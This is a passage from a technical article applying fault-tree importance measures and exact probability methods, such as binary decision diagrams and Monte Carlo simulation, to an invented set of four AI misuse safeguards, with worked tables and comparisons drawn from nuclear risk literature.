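The min-cut upper bound avoids probabilities above one, but it does not cure the problem either. The table compares the methods, each with and without the removal of redundant cut sets:

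| Safeguard | Exact | Sum, failure probability set to one | Sum, redundant cut sets removed | Min-cut bound, failure probability set to one | Min-cut bound, redundant cut sets removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1.045 | 1.074 | 0.744 | 1.040 | 0.887 |
| C | 1.463 | 1.702 | 1.405 | 1.252 | 1.242 |
| V | 1.403 | 1.446 | 1.074 | 1.226 | 1.192 |
| F | 1.015 | 1.083 | 0.711 | 1.045 | 0.862 |

When the analyst uses the shortcut of setting a failure probability to one, both approximations rank screening of fine-tuning data above refusal training. The exact calculation ranks them the other way round, but the two values are so close that fairly small errors can reverse the order. Removing redundant cut sets restores the right order but gives both safeguards impossible values. When the analyst uses the sum, it also reduces the RAW of customer vetting (V) to 1.07, even though losing that safeguard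 would raise the probability of harm to 0.94.

Capping the sums at one fails here too, because with the shortcut every RAW would be exactly 1.

If all four failure probabilities are a hundred times smaller, the choice of method hardly matters. The sum gives R a RAW of 74.7 with the shortcut and 74.4 after redundant cut sets are removed, and the exact value is 74.5. Making one failure certain adds little error in this case, because each remaining failure is still improbable.

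Setting a failure probability to one is not wrong in itself. Borgonovo and Smith state that it gives the correct RAW if the analyst does not use the rare-event approximation and the basic events are independent. For the example, the exact formula subtracts P(RCV) and P(RCF) from the sum of the cut sets. With C's failure probability set to one, it gives

0.9 + 0.36 + 0.8 − 0.36 − 0.72 = 0.98

The overlap term for R, C and V cancels the 0.36 contributed by the redundant cut set RV, so the analyst does not have to remove RV by hand.

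## Which importance measures still work when failures are likely?

Birnbaum importance, risk reduction worth (RRW) and fractional contribution all remain informative when safeguards often fail, if the analyst calculates them from exact probabilities. Fussell-Vesely importance, one of the two measures nuclear analysts use most, is less reliable. In the four-safeguard example, it ranks screening fine-tuning data above customer vetting, so a company that followed that ranking would improve the wrong safeguard.

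### The measures side by side

Birnbaum importance is the probability of harm if a safeguard fails minus the probability of harm if it works perfectly. For the output classifier, this is 0.98 − 0.36 = 0.62. Borgonovo and Smith (2025), in *Importance Measures from Complex Reliability Simulations*, define it as the probability that a component is critical, meaning that the other components are in a state where this one decides whether the system fails. Screening of fine-tuning data is critical only when the classifier has failed and the refusals have held, so its Birnbaum importance is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

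The classifier's RRW is the present probability divided by the probability with a perfect classifier, which is 0.67/0.36 = 1.86. Its fractional contribution is the share of the present probability that a perfect classifier would remove, which is 0.31/0.67 = 0.46. Because RRW = 1/(1 − fractional contribution), the two measures always rank safeguards in the same order.

A safeguard's Fussell-Vesely importance is the probability, given that harm has occurred, that at least one cut set containing the safeguard's failure has occurred. The classifier's failure is in two cut sets, RC and FC. At least one of them occurs with probability 0.49, and harm occurs with probability 0.67, so the classifier's importance is 0.49/0.67 = 0.73. Summing the cut set probabilities instead gives (0.45 + 0.40)/1.21 = 0.70.

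| Safeguard | Birnbaum | RRW | Fractional contribution | Fussell-Vesely, exact | Fussell-Vesely, summed cut sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, refusal training | 0.30 | 1.68 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| C, output classifier | 0.62 | 1.86 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| V, customer vetting | 0.45 | 1.37 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| F, screening of fine-tuning data | 0.05 | 1.06 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Refusal training and screening have almost the same RAW, but their RRWs are far apart. The reason is visible in a formula from Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, who call fractional contribution "criticality importance":

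Fractional contribution = Birnbaum importance × q / P(top)

The formula for RAW − 1 is the same as the one for fractional contribution, except that 1 − q replaces q. For refusal training, q is 0.9 and 1 − q is 0.1, so its fractional contribution of 0.40 is nine times its RAW − 1.

The fractional contributions add up to 1.19, so they can't be read as shares of a total. Of the 670 harmful campaigns in every 1,000, 274 involve a single cut set, and repairing either of its two safeguards would have prevented the harm. Another 252 involve two cut sets with one safeguard in common, and only repairing that safeguard would have prevented the harm. In the remaining 144, all four safeguards failed and no single repair would have helped. Counting every single repair that would have prevented harm gives 2 × 274 + 252 = 800, and 800/670 = 1.19.

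### Two measures under one name

Screening has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.60 but a fractional contribution of 0.06. Out of 1,000 campaigns, the Fussell-Vesely measure includes all 400 in which F and C both fail. Fractional contribution includes only the 40 of these in which the refusals held, because in the other 360 the misuser could have succeeded without any fine-tuning. If all four failure probabilities were a hundred times smaller, a third failure would rarely coincide with the other two, and the measures would nearly agree, at 0.332 and 0.329.

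The gap is also wide for refusal training, at 0.94 and 0.40. If refusals always held against prompts, the probability of harm would fall from 0.67 to 0.40. Someone who read 0.94 as the share of harm removed would expect it to fall to 0.04, which is the present probability that refusals hold against prompts and the misuser succeeds through fine-tuning. That sequence would become ten times as likely if refusals always held, because many misusers who now succeed with prompts could still use fine-tuning.

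Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024), in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*, examine the confusion between these two measures. In their example tree, the system fails if any two of its three components, A, B and C, fail. When all three fail, the cut sets AB and AC have occurred, so the case counts towards A's Fussell-Vesely importance. But a perfect A would not have saved the system, because BC has occurred too. Analysts want an importance measure that shows how much risk would disappear if a component became perfect, or how much would be added if its failure probability doubled. Bäckström and colleagues show that fractional contribution measures both. For example, doubling the failure probability of customer vetting from 0.4 to 0.8 would raise the probability of harm by 0.18, or 27 percent. Refusal training and screening already have failure probabilities above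 0.5, which cannot be doubled, but analysts can still calculate how much risk would disappear if either safeguard were perfect.

Fussell-Vesely importance is imprecise even when it is calculated exactly. Bäckström and colleagues write that the imprecision is part of its definition, and the example supports this. Perfect vetting would reduce the probability of harm by 0.18 and perfect screening by only 0.04, yet both the summed and the exact versions rank screening higher. The exact version also ranks refusal training above the classifier, which the summed version does not, so the exact version gives the worse ranking in this example.

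The summed version has a different defect, which is that it would give the same figures of 0.67, 0.70, 0.30 and 0.33 for a product whose safeguards almost never fail. Each cut set in the example contains two failures, so dividing every failure probability by 100 divides each cut set's probability and their total by 10,000, and the ratios stay the same. Fractional contribution calculated from sums also gives these four figures, because the two definitions coincide under the rare-event approximation. An analyst who only adds up cut sets therefore cannot notice that the definitions differ.

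Some software mixes approximate and exact calculations. PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance*, a page of its reliability manual, gives the practical calculation as the sum of the probabilities of the cut sets containing an event, divided by the exact probability of the top event. The page describes this approximation as suitable when probabilities are small and cut sets are nearly mutually exclusive. In the example, it would give refusal training an importance of 0.81/0.67 = 1.21 and the classifier 1.27, although this measure cannot exceed one.

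Inconsistent naming makes these measures harder to tell apart. Bäckström and colleagues note that some works use the two terms interchangeably, and Laitonen and Niemelä apply the name Fussell-Vesely to the formula for fractional contribution. Borgonovo and Smith use a different definition, the probability that the component has failed given that the system has failed. For screening, this probability is 0.81, because it includes campaigns in which screening failed but made no difference, since the misuser got past vetting and refusals while the classifier held. A report could give the "Fussell-Vesely importance" of screening as 0.06, 0.33, 0.60 or 0.81, depending on the definition used.

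The choice can change how a company classifies a safeguard. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards describes a rule used in some nuclear applications, under which a component is highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.1, if its RAW is above 100, or if its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.005 and its RAW is above 2. Screening has a RAW of 1.01, so it is highly significant only if its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.1. Values of 0.33, 0.60 and 0.81 meet that condition, but 0.06 does not.

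Bäckström and colleagues recommend fractional contribution for setting priorities. They would keep Fussell-Vesely importance for comparisons with old results, or as an approximation when speed matters more than precision. RiskSpectrum is to label fractional contribution "FC/FV" and the older measure "FVH", for "historical". The exact Fussell-Vesely figure is still useful in an investigation. From it, the company learns that the fine-tuning route was open in 60 percent of harmful campaigns, which is worth knowing even though closing that route alone would have prevented few of them.

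### Predicting the effect of a partial improvement

A company that works on a safeguard will usually make it somewhat better, not perfect. Birnbaum importance suits this case because the probability of harm is a straight-line function of each failure probability when failures are independent:

P(top) = Birnbaum importance × q + P(top if perfect)

Haugen and Rausand introduce the measure as a derivative, the rate at which the probability of the top event changes with q. A derivative normally predicts only small changes well, but this one is exact for a change of any size because the probability of the top event is linear in q. Cutting the failure probability of refusal training from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the probability of harm by 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.030, from 0.67 to 0.64. Cutting the classifier's from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers it by 0.062. The same multiplication explains why, in the earlier comparison,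 halving the failure probability of vetting did more than halving that of screening. The reductions were 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09 for vetting and 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 for screening.

The slope has to come from the exact formula. Differentiating the plain sum, RC + RV + FC, gives a slope for screening equal to C's failure probability, 0.5, which is ten times too high. The slope for the classifier becomes 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, which is impossible because a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. RRW calculated from sums is 1.49 for screening and 1.42 for vetting, so it wrongly ranks screening above vetting, as the Fussell-Vesely columns do.

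Vetting ranks above refusal training by Birnbaum importance but below it by fractional contribution. Each ranking is right for a different kind of improvement. If the company can lower any failure probability by 0.1, harm falls by 0.045 for vetting and 0.030 for refusal training. If it can lower any of them by a tenth of its present value, harm falls by 0.018 for vetting and 0.027 for refusal training, because a tenth of refusal training's 0.9 is more than a tenth of vetting's 0.4.

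PTC's *Reliability Importance Analysis* similarly recommends Birnbaum importance when the same effort lowers every event's probability by the same amount, and criticality importance when only events with high probabilities can be improved. The second condition often holds for pumps and valves, since a component that fails once in ten thousand demands is hard to improve. That condition is less useful for AI safeguards, because all of them may have high failure probabilities.

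Haugen and Rausand also suggest using Birnbaum importance to decide which rough estimates are worth spending time to improve. The probability of harm stays between 0.63 and 0.68 as the failure probability of screening varies from zero to one, but ranges from 0.49 to 0.94 when the failure probability of vetting varies instead. Since published tests give little support for either of the failure probabilities invented for this example, a company in this position should measure its vetting first.

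### The argument over pairs of measures

Analysts seldom rely on a single importance measure. The Advisory Committee wrote in 2000 that Fussell-Vesely importance and RAW were commonly used, and Birnbaum importance occasionally. Laitonen and Niemelä argue for replacing Fussell-Vesely and RAW with Birnbaum importance and the failure probability.

Their main objection is that the usual pair contains less information than it appears to. With "Fussell-Vesely" in their sense of fractional contribution, the two measures obey

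RAW = 1 + fractional contribution × (1/q − 1)

Anyone who knows a component's failure probability, q, and one of the measures can calculate the other, whatever the design of the system. For the classifier, with q = 0.5, the formula gives 1 + 0.46 × 1 = 1.46. Birnbaum importance, however, does not depend on the component's own q. On a chart with q on the horizontal axis and Birnbaum importance on the vertical axis, a component moves left when it becomes more reliable and up or down when the rest of the system changes.

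Laitonen and Niemelä also show how confusing the usual pair of measures, Fussell-Vesely importance and RAW, becomes after an improvement. Their final pumping system has two parallel lines, each with a pump and a valve. Making one pump ten times more reliable reduces the system's failure probability from 0.0000121 to 0.00000302. If an analyst classes a component as high-risk when its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.1 and its RAW is above 1,000, the improved pump moves from medium to high risk. The valve next to it moves from low to high risk, even though the valve itself hasn't changed. This happens because both measures express importance relative to the total risk, which has fallen.

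The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the four-safeguard example. If the company halves vetting's failure probability, screening's fractional contribution rises from 0.060 to 0.069, while its Birnbaum importance stays at 0.05. But halving the classifier's failure probability does raise vetting's Birnbaum importance, from 0.45 to 0.675, because the outcome depends on vetting more often when the classifier is stronger. Laitonen and Niemelä's chart has similar shifts, which they regard as real changes in the safety margin.

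The argument for keeping RAW and RRW is that people can use them to answer practical questions. A manager deciding whether to switch off a classifier wants to know how much risk would rise without it, and a Birnbaum importance of 0.62 does not give that increase directly. Vrbanic and Basic (2024), in *Consideration of quantitative risk reduction and risk achievement measures*, still use the distinction that Vesely and colleagues drew in 1983 between reducing risk and keeping it from rising, but they point out that the two measures depend on each other.

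It takes one multiplication to find out. Birnbaum importance is the sum of what the company would gain from a perfect safeguard (Birnbaum × q) and what it would lose if the safeguard disappeared (Birnbaum × (1 − q)):

| Safeguard | q | Birnbaum | Harm removed if perfect | Harm added if lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| V | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
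| F | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The last two columns give RRW and RAW as differences instead of ratios. Haugen and Rausand call the RRW difference the improvement potential. Readers can calculate both ratios and the fractional contribution from the table and P(top) = 0.67.

Part of the disagreement dates to 1998, when *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications* (Cheok, Parry and Sherry) discussed how far regulators could rely on the common measures. W. E. Vesely, the lead writer of the 1983 report, replied in the same journal. Laitonen and Niemelä cite both as stating that Fussell-Vesely importance and RAW have no functional or direct relation, which would be a good reason to report the two together. Their own equation does relate the two, but only for a reader who also knows the failure probability q. For example, refusal training and the classifier have similar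 fractional contributions, 0.40 and 0.46, but losing the classifier would add ten times as much harm as losing refusal training. A second measure therefore gives readers new information if the report leaves out the failure probabilities, though printing those probabilities would give them the same information more plainly.

Cheok and colleagues point out that the importance of a group of components has no simple relation to the importance of its members, a problem that switching pairs does not solve. Some common measures therefore do not realistically predict what happens when an input changes. Birnbaum importance is exact for one safeguard at a time, but the predicted reductions cannot simply be added when a company improves several at once.

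Karanta, in *Importance measures for the dynamic flowgraph methodology*, writes that users usually want a ranking that is insensitive to uncertainties, and that relative measures usually provide this better than absolute ones. Suppose the company doesn't know whether it faces one determined misuser a year or twenty. Perfect vetting would prevent between 0.18 and 3.6 harmful campaigns a year, but 27 percent of them in either case. The percentage is the more robust number to publish, but it doesn't give a more robust ranking here, because dividing every safeguard's improvement potential by the same total leaves the order unchanged.

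For AI safeguards that often fail, Laitonen and Niemelä's pair of measures seems the better default, reported with the probability of harm. The Advisory Committee prefers the simpler approach of calculating how each option changes the total risk, and using importance measures where that is difficult. The direct calculation isn't difficult with four safeguards.

### What Birnbaum importance leaves out

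Birnbaum importance does not depend on the component's own failure probability, q, which Haugen and Rausand remark may count as a weakness. In Laitonen and Niemelä's original single-line pumping system, the pipe and the pump both have a Birnbaum importance of about 1, the highest possible, because the failure of either stops the flow. But the pump fails a thousand times as often, so a perfect pump would remove about 99 percent of the risk and a perfect pipe only about 0.1 percent. Reporting q alongside Birnbaum importance shows this difference.

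Even q only sets an upper limit on the improvement. The improvement potential of 0.27 for refusal training assumes that a company can make refusals perfect, which nobody has done. If a model's weights are published, the developer may not be able to lower R's failure probability at all, since misusers can remove the refusals from their own copy. R's Birnbaum importance would not reflect this limit.

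An analyst therefore needs to estimate how far each failure probability could realistically fall and what that would cost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company could reduce the failure probability of refusal training from 0.9 to 0.7, of vetting from 0.4 to 0.3, or of screening from 0.8 to 0.2. The probability of harm would fall by 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06, 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045, or 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, respectively. Improving refusal training would reduce the probability of harm the most, even though its Birnbaum importance is lower than vetting's. Improving screening would reduce it the least, even though screening's failure probability would fall by far the most.

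## How do exact methods work, and what do they cost?

An exact calculation for four safeguards takes a few minutes by hand, but the work can double with each safeguard added. Nuclear models with thousands of basic events still need shortcuts. Several methods give exactly 0.67 for the example, and they differ mainly in how fast the work grows.

### Listing every combination

The most direct method is to list every combination of failed and working safeguards, calculate the probability of each, and add up the probabilities of those that lead to harm. *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized* (2024) defines the probability of system failure as this sum. In its example, the system fails if a fails along with b, c or both, and the failure probabilities of a, b and c are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.4. Three of the eight combinations cause system failure, with probabilities of 0.032, 0.048 and 0.288, so the exact answer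 is 0.368. Adding the probabilities of the cut sets ab and ac would give 0.40.

Four safeguards have sixteen combinations, and eight of them lead to harm:

| Safeguards that fail | Probability |
|---|---|
| R, C, V and F | 0.144 |
| R, C and F | 0.216 |
| R, C and V | 0.036 |
| R and C | 0.054 |
| R, V and F | 0.144 |
| R and V | 0.036 |
| C, V and F | 0.016 |
| C and F | 0.024 |
| Total | 0.670 |

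A campaign can match only one row, so there are no overlaps to subtract. With 20 basic events there are 1,048,576 combinations, which an ordinary computer can work through in seconds, so this method is enough for a company whose fault tree has about 20 safeguards. With 30 events there are more than a billion combinations, and with 40 there are more than a trillion.

Calculating gate by gate instead, from the bottom of the tree to the top, takes only one step per gate. *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized* restricts this shortcut to trees in which no event feeds more than one gate. In the four-safeguard example, R and C each feed two AND gates, so combining the three gates as if they were independent just gives the min-cut upper bound again, 0.789.

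### Building a binary decision diagram

A binary decision diagram (BDD) also sorts campaigns into cases that exclude each other, but it takes the safeguards one at a time and stops as soon as the rest can't change the outcome. Each step splits the calculation into the case where a safeguard has failed, weighted by q, and the case where it holds, weighted by 1 − q. The logical form of this split is called the Shannon expansion. Bryant (1986) showed in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* how to turn repeated splits into a compact graph, mainly for checking logic circuit designs. Two papers from 1993, one by Antoine Rauzy and one by Olivier Coudert and Jean-Christophe Madre, applied these graphs to fault trees.

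In the four-safeguard example, suppose the analyst takes the safeguards in the order C, R, F, V. If C has failed, a failure of either R or F is enough to cause harm, through the cut sets RC and FC. The cut set RV adds nothing in this case, because R's failure is already enough. If C holds, harm occurs only if R and V both fail.

The analyst then splits both cases on R. When C and R have both failed, the misuser succeeds whatever F and V do, so this branch ends. When C has failed and R holds, F decides the outcome. When C holds and R has failed, V decides it, and when both hold there is no harm. The finished graph has five decision nodes:

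| Node | Safeguard | If it has failed | If it holds | Probability of harm from this node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | go to node 2 | go to node 4 | 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.67 |
| 2 | R | harm | go to node 3 | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 |
| 3 | F | harm | no harm | 0.8 |
| 4 | R | go to node 5 | no harm | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 |
| 5 | V | harm | no harm | 0.4 |

The analyst fills in the last column from the bottom of the graph upward. Nodes 3 and 5 each require only one failure probability. Node 2 uses the result for node 3, node 4 uses the result for node 5, and combining the two branches at node 1 gives 0.67.

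Three paths through the graph end in harm. They are the same three sequences as in the event tree, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.04 and 0.18. The analyst can add these probabilities because no campaign can follow more than one path.

The same graph gives the importance measures. For the Birnbaum importance of refusal training, the analyst looks at both nodes where R appears. A campaign reaches node 2 with probability 0.5, and there the failure of R raises the probability of harm from 0.8 to 1. A campaign reaches node 4 with probability 0.5 too, and there the failure of R raises it from 0 to 0.4. Together this makes

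0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30

The other three safeguards have one node each. Their Birnbaum importances are 0.98 − 0.36 = 0.62 for C, 0.45 for V (the probability of reaching node 5), and 0.05 for F (the probability of reaching node 3). In *Binary Decision Diagrams for Reliability Studies*, Rauzy (2008) gives a rule that finds a Birnbaum importance in one pass through the graph. He also notes that for many real models the exact rankings differ from those based on the rare-event approximation, and that most practitioners and regulators ignore the difference.

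An analyst can also easily use a finished graph to test several improvements together, which can't be done by simply adding the effects calculated from Birnbaum importance. Suppose the company lowers the failure probability of refusal training from 0.9 to 0.7 and that of vetting from 0.4 to 0.3. Only the numbers in the graph change. Node 2 becomes 0.94, node 4 becomes 0.21, and the probability of harm falls to 0.575. This is a reduction of 0.095, slightly less than the 0.105 found by adding the separate effects of the two improvements.

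### How the order changes the size of the graph

A complete tree of yes-or-no branches for four safeguards would have 15 decision nodes. Bryant's graphs are smaller because the program deletes any node whose two branches lead to the same place and keeps only one copy of identical parts of the graph.

With the order C, R, F, V, only deletion shrinks the graph. The order C, F, V, R needs only four nodes, because the branch in which checking C and F doesn't settle the outcome and the branch in which V has failed can both lead to the same node for R. The order V, F, R, C needs seven, because V and F share no cut set, so the program must still distinguish four cases after checking them. All these graphs give 0.67.

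With more safeguards the differences become enormous. Bryant analyses a function that, read as a fault tree, has n separate routes to harm, each guarded by its own pair of safeguards. If the order keeps each pair together, the graph has 2n + 2 nodes, including one end node for harm and one for no harm. If the order lists the first safeguard of every pair before the second safeguard of any, the graph has 2^(n+1):

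| Separate routes | Nodes with pairs kept together | Nodes with pairs split up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 22 | 2,048 |
| 20 | 42 | 2,097,152 |

Bryant explains the growth by imagining a machine that reads the inputs one by one and stores whatever still affects the result. When the pairs are kept together, the machine needs to store only whether some route is already open and whether the first safeguard on the current route has failed. When the pairs are split up, it has to store exactly which of the n first safeguards have failed, which has 2^n possibilities. No two routes share a safeguard in this tree, so the min-cut upper bound would give the exact answer with one multiplication per route. A badly ordered graph can therefore take far more computation than the approximation it replaces, even when the approximation is exact.

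Evaluating a finished graph is fast because the program calculates each node once, stores the result, and reuses it wherever another branch leads to that node. The time is therefore proportional to the number of nodes, not the number of paths. The well-ordered graph for 20 routes has 1,048,575 paths to harm but only 40 decision nodes to evaluate.

Finding the best order is itself a hard problem, so programs rely on rules of thumb. Many of the rules Rauzy describes go through the tree branch by branch, which tends to keep related events close together. A rule that works well on one model may work badly on another, so he suggests shuffling the gates' inputs more or less at random, applying the rule, and starting again if the graph gets too big. Some circuit-design programs change the order during the calculation, but Rauzy reports that this takes far too long for large reliability models.

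A good order does not always exist. Bryant proves that the graphs for multiplying two whole numbers grow exponentially with the number of digits, whatever the order. In his tests, some had more than 100,000 nodes for numbers just over ten binary digits long. Fault trees, however, rarely resemble multiplication circuits.

### Why no known method is fast for every tree

The problem itself is hard, whether or not one uses BDDs. According to Rauzy, calculating a fault tree's exact probability is #P-hard even for coherent trees, meaning that it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

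If every safeguard fails with probability 0.5, all combinations of working and failed safeguards are equally likely, so the probability of harm is the number of harmful combinations divided by the total number of combinations. For the four-safeguard tree, it would be 8/16. A program that could quickly calculate the exact probability for any tree could therefore also quickly count the tree's harmful combinations, and nobody has found a way to do that for every tree.

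This is the worst case, so a given tree may not be hard. Nusbaumer (2007), in *Analytical Solutions of Linked Fault Tree Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, converted a complete accident sequence for the Leibstadt plant, with about 3,650 basic events, into a BDD of more than 1.5 million nodes, or roughly 410 per event. Full enumeration would have to cover 2³⁶⁵⁰ combinations. A computer can evaluate a graph of that size almost instantly. Most of the effort went into building the BDD, and Nusbaumer wrote a program for this that combined several ways of improving the variable order.

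That was only one sequence, and a plant model has many. Rauzy wrote the following year that exact evaluation of the nuclear industry's large event-tree models was still not feasible, and Han repeated in 2023 that a BDD could not solve a full plant model. *Notes on Computational Uncertainties in Probabilistic Risk/Safety Assessment* (2018) argues that this limit on computation determines how analysts design their models and which decisions the models can support. A company with a few dozen AI safeguards is unlikely to reach that limit unless it models each product, customer group and attack method separately.

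### Starting from the list of cut sets

Nuclear programs already produce lists of cut sets, so one compromise is to make the calculation exact for the list instead of the whole tree. One way is to rewrite the list as disjoint products, which are combinations of failures and successes, no two of which can occur together. Wang, Bäckström and Krcal (2014), in *Quantification of MCS with BDD, Accuracy and Inclusion of Success*, illustrate this with the cut sets A, D and BC. They count A as it is, D only when A has not occurred, and BC only when neither A nor D has occurred.

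In the four-safeguard example, the analyst can keep RC, count RV only when C works, and count FC only when R works. The products are 0.45, 0.18 and 0.04, the same as the probabilities of the harmful paths in the BDD.

The order matters here too. If the analyst starts with RV, which has probability 0.36, then FC counts only when R and V haven't both failed. Either R holds, or R has failed and V holds, so FC splits into two products, 0.04 and 0.216. RC then counts only when both V and F hold, which adds 0.054. The total is still 0.67, but it takes four products instead of three. In a long list, each cut set may split many times. For the 20 separate routes above, this procedure produces 1,048,575 products, one for each harmful path in the BDD. The BDD itself stays small because its paths share nodes.

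Not every program that uses decision diagrams is exact. Rauzy describes a related graph, the zero-suppressed BDD, which stores a long list of cut sets compactly. Its rule for calculating probabilities leaves out the factor 1 − q on the branch where an event does not occur. Applied to C in the example, that rule gives

0.5 × (0.9 + 0.8) + 0.36 = 1.21

This is again the plain sum of the cut set probabilities. An analyst who reads that a program uses BDDs should therefore check which kind.

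### How RiskSpectrum limits the work

The nuclear risk program RiskSpectrum builds an ordinary BDD from a cut-set list, using a procedure described by Wang and colleagues. The program picks an event, works out which cut sets remain if the event has occurred and which remain if it has not, and repeats this on each branch until the outcome is certain. It picks each event from the remaining cut sets, partly by how often the event appears in them. In the four-safeguard list, R and C would come first on that criterion because each appears twice.

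To keep the graph small, the program can treat some events approximately. On the branch where such an event has failed, it looks only at the cut sets that contain the event, and then combines the result with all the other cut sets as if the two groups were independent. If C is the approximate event, the cut sets that contain it have probability 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49, and the remaining cut set, RV, has 0.36. The result is

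0.49 + (1 − 0.49) × 0.36 = 0.674

The exact value is 0.67, so the error is under one percent. If R is the approximate event instead, RC and RV have a combined probability of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and FC has a probability of 0.40, which together give 0.778. That is 16 percent too high, almost as bad as the min-cut upper bound for the whole list. The two groups now share C, which fails half the time, whereas in the first calculation they shared R, which nearly always fails.

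Wang and colleagues point out that the error is very small if the event being approximated is improbable. In their test on a full plant model, they therefore treated an event exactly if its probability was above 0.01 or if it contributed more than 1 percent of the total. All four AI safeguards would meet that rule for exact treatment.

The program also divides the list. It first estimates the total with the min-cut upper bound, then puts the most probable cut sets into the BDD and leaves the rest to the bound. In the plant test the BDD part covered 99.95 percent of the total. If Q(BDD) and Q(rest) are the probabilities of the two parts, the program combines them as

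P(top) ≈ Q(BDD) + (1 − Q(BDD)) × Q(rest)

The user can limit the number of nodes. If the graph would exceed the limit, the program moves more cut sets from the BDD to the bound, which reduces accuracy when failures are likely. In the four-safeguard example, if the BDD contained only RC, the combined result would be 0.789, and building the graph would not improve it.

Event trees need an additional step because the calculation must also include the safeguards that work. Wang and colleagues give an example in which component A fails with probability 0.1 and component B with probability 0.5. One safety function fails if either component fails, and another fails only if both do. In the sequence of interest, the first function fails and the second works. This happens when exactly one component fails, so the probability is 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50.

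Leaving out the success gives 0.55. A simple correction multiplies each cut set's probability by 0.95, the overall probability that the second function works, and gives 0.525. This is still too high, because once A has failed, the second function works only if B holds, which has a probability of 0.5, not 0.95. RiskSpectrum builds another BDD for the successes and merges it with the BDD for the failures, so each branch gets the right probability. The merged graph gives 0.50.

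Another way to handle successes is to subtract, as Park and Jung do in their method for sites with several reactors. In the four-safeguard example, the probability that R and V fail while C holds is P(RV) − P(RVC), or 0.36 − 0.18 = 0.18. This is exact if both terms are. But when two large terms nearly cancel, a modest error in either can exceed the difference. Han warns that subtraction can give very inaccurate results if the program converts too few cut sets to BDDs. In one test, it gave a probability of −0.00065 for a sequence whose simulated probability was 0.00136.

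### What changes for mutually exclusive events

RiskSpectrum's formula for combining the two parts of a list assumes that they can occur together. If some events in the list exclude each other, subtracting an overlap could make the result too low, as it did earlier for two exclusive routes. The program therefore used to add the two parts in such cases:

P(top) ≈ Q(BDD) + Q(rest)

Addition never gives too low a result, but it can give one that is far too high. In an invented example, a misuser has to commit to one of two products at the start of a campaign and picks each half the time. For either product, the cut sets in the BDD cause harm with probability 0.6, and the leftover cut sets with probability 0.5. Adding these gives 1.1, because addition counts campaigns in which both parts cause harm twice. If the two parts are independent for a given product, the probability of harm is 0.6 + 0.4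 × 0.5 = 0.8.

Bäckström and colleagues (2026) describe this as a corner case in which the BDD method could be less accurate than the min-cut upper bound alone. It occurs only when there are both mutually exclusive events and a leftover part with a high probability, which they expect mainly in models of very strong earthquakes. Enlarging the BDD until nothing significant is left over would solve the problem, but the graph becomes too big when cut sets are long.

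They solve this by sorting the leftover cut sets by the exclusive event each contains. The program combines each group into a single artificial event, calculates its probability with the min-cut upper bound, and attaches it to the matching branch of the BDD. In the example, the graph first splits on the product that the misuser chose. Each branch has a BDD part with probability 0.6 and an artificial event with probability 0.5, which combine to give 0.8.

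The bundles are still approximate, because the program treats each one as independent of the other events on its branch. To save time, the program also leaves a few very improbable cut sets out of the graph. Bäckström and colleagues explain the new method with formulas but give no measurements of how much it improves the results for a real plant.

### Simulation becomes cheap

Likely failures make exact calculation no easier, but they help a great deal with simulation. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the share of random draws that end in harm is an estimate of P(top). For n independent draws, the typical relative error (one standard deviation divided by the true value) is

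relative error = √[(1 − P) / (n × P)]

With P = 0.67 and 10,000 draws, this is 0.7 percent, so the estimate will usually lie within about 0.005 of the exact value. The number of draws needed for the same relative error rises steeply as failures become rarer:

| Failure probabilities | P(top) | Draws for a relative error of 0.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 10,000 |
| Halved | 0.235 | 66,000 |
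| Divided by 10 | 0.0116 | 1.7 million |
| Divided by 100 | 0.00012 | 170 million |

When harm is rare, nearly every simulated draw ends without it and adds little information about its probability. If that probability is 0.00012, a simulation of 10,000 draws would produce about one harmful campaign on average, and often none. Nuclear analysts therefore had good reason to avoid plain simulation for ordinary accidents, but that reason disappears when safeguards often fail.

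The same contrast appears within a single earthquake model. In Han's 2023 comparison, a simulation with a billion draws had a relative error of 0.01 percent for a sequence with probability 0.46 and nearly 10 percent for one with probability about one in a million. The formula above would give about 3 percent for the rarer sequence. Han does not explain how the program estimated its errors, so the larger figure is safer to use.

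Estimating the difference between two options takes more care than estimating the total for one. If the company halves the failure probability of fine-tuning screening, the probability of harm falls from 0.67 to 0.65. Two separate simulations of 10,000 draws each would estimate that 0.02 difference with a typical error of 0.0067, a third of the difference. If the analyst uses the same random numbers in both simulations, the outcomes differ only in the roughly 200 draws where better screening would have prevented the harm, and the typical error drops to 0.0014.

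Han notes that simulation gives a probability but no list of cut sets. It also can't include corrections that analysts later make to the list, such as allowing for operators repairing a failure. Han recommends it as a check on other methods. The missing list hardly matters for a company with a small misuse tree, which can write down the cut sets by hand.

### Adding up the ways to prevent harm

When failures are likely, successes are rarer, and an analyst can apply the rare-event approximation to them instead. *Binary Decision Diagrams for Fault Tree Analysis* (Sinnamon, 1996) defines a path set as a list of components that prevents the top event if all of them work. A path set is minimal if no component can be left off the list.

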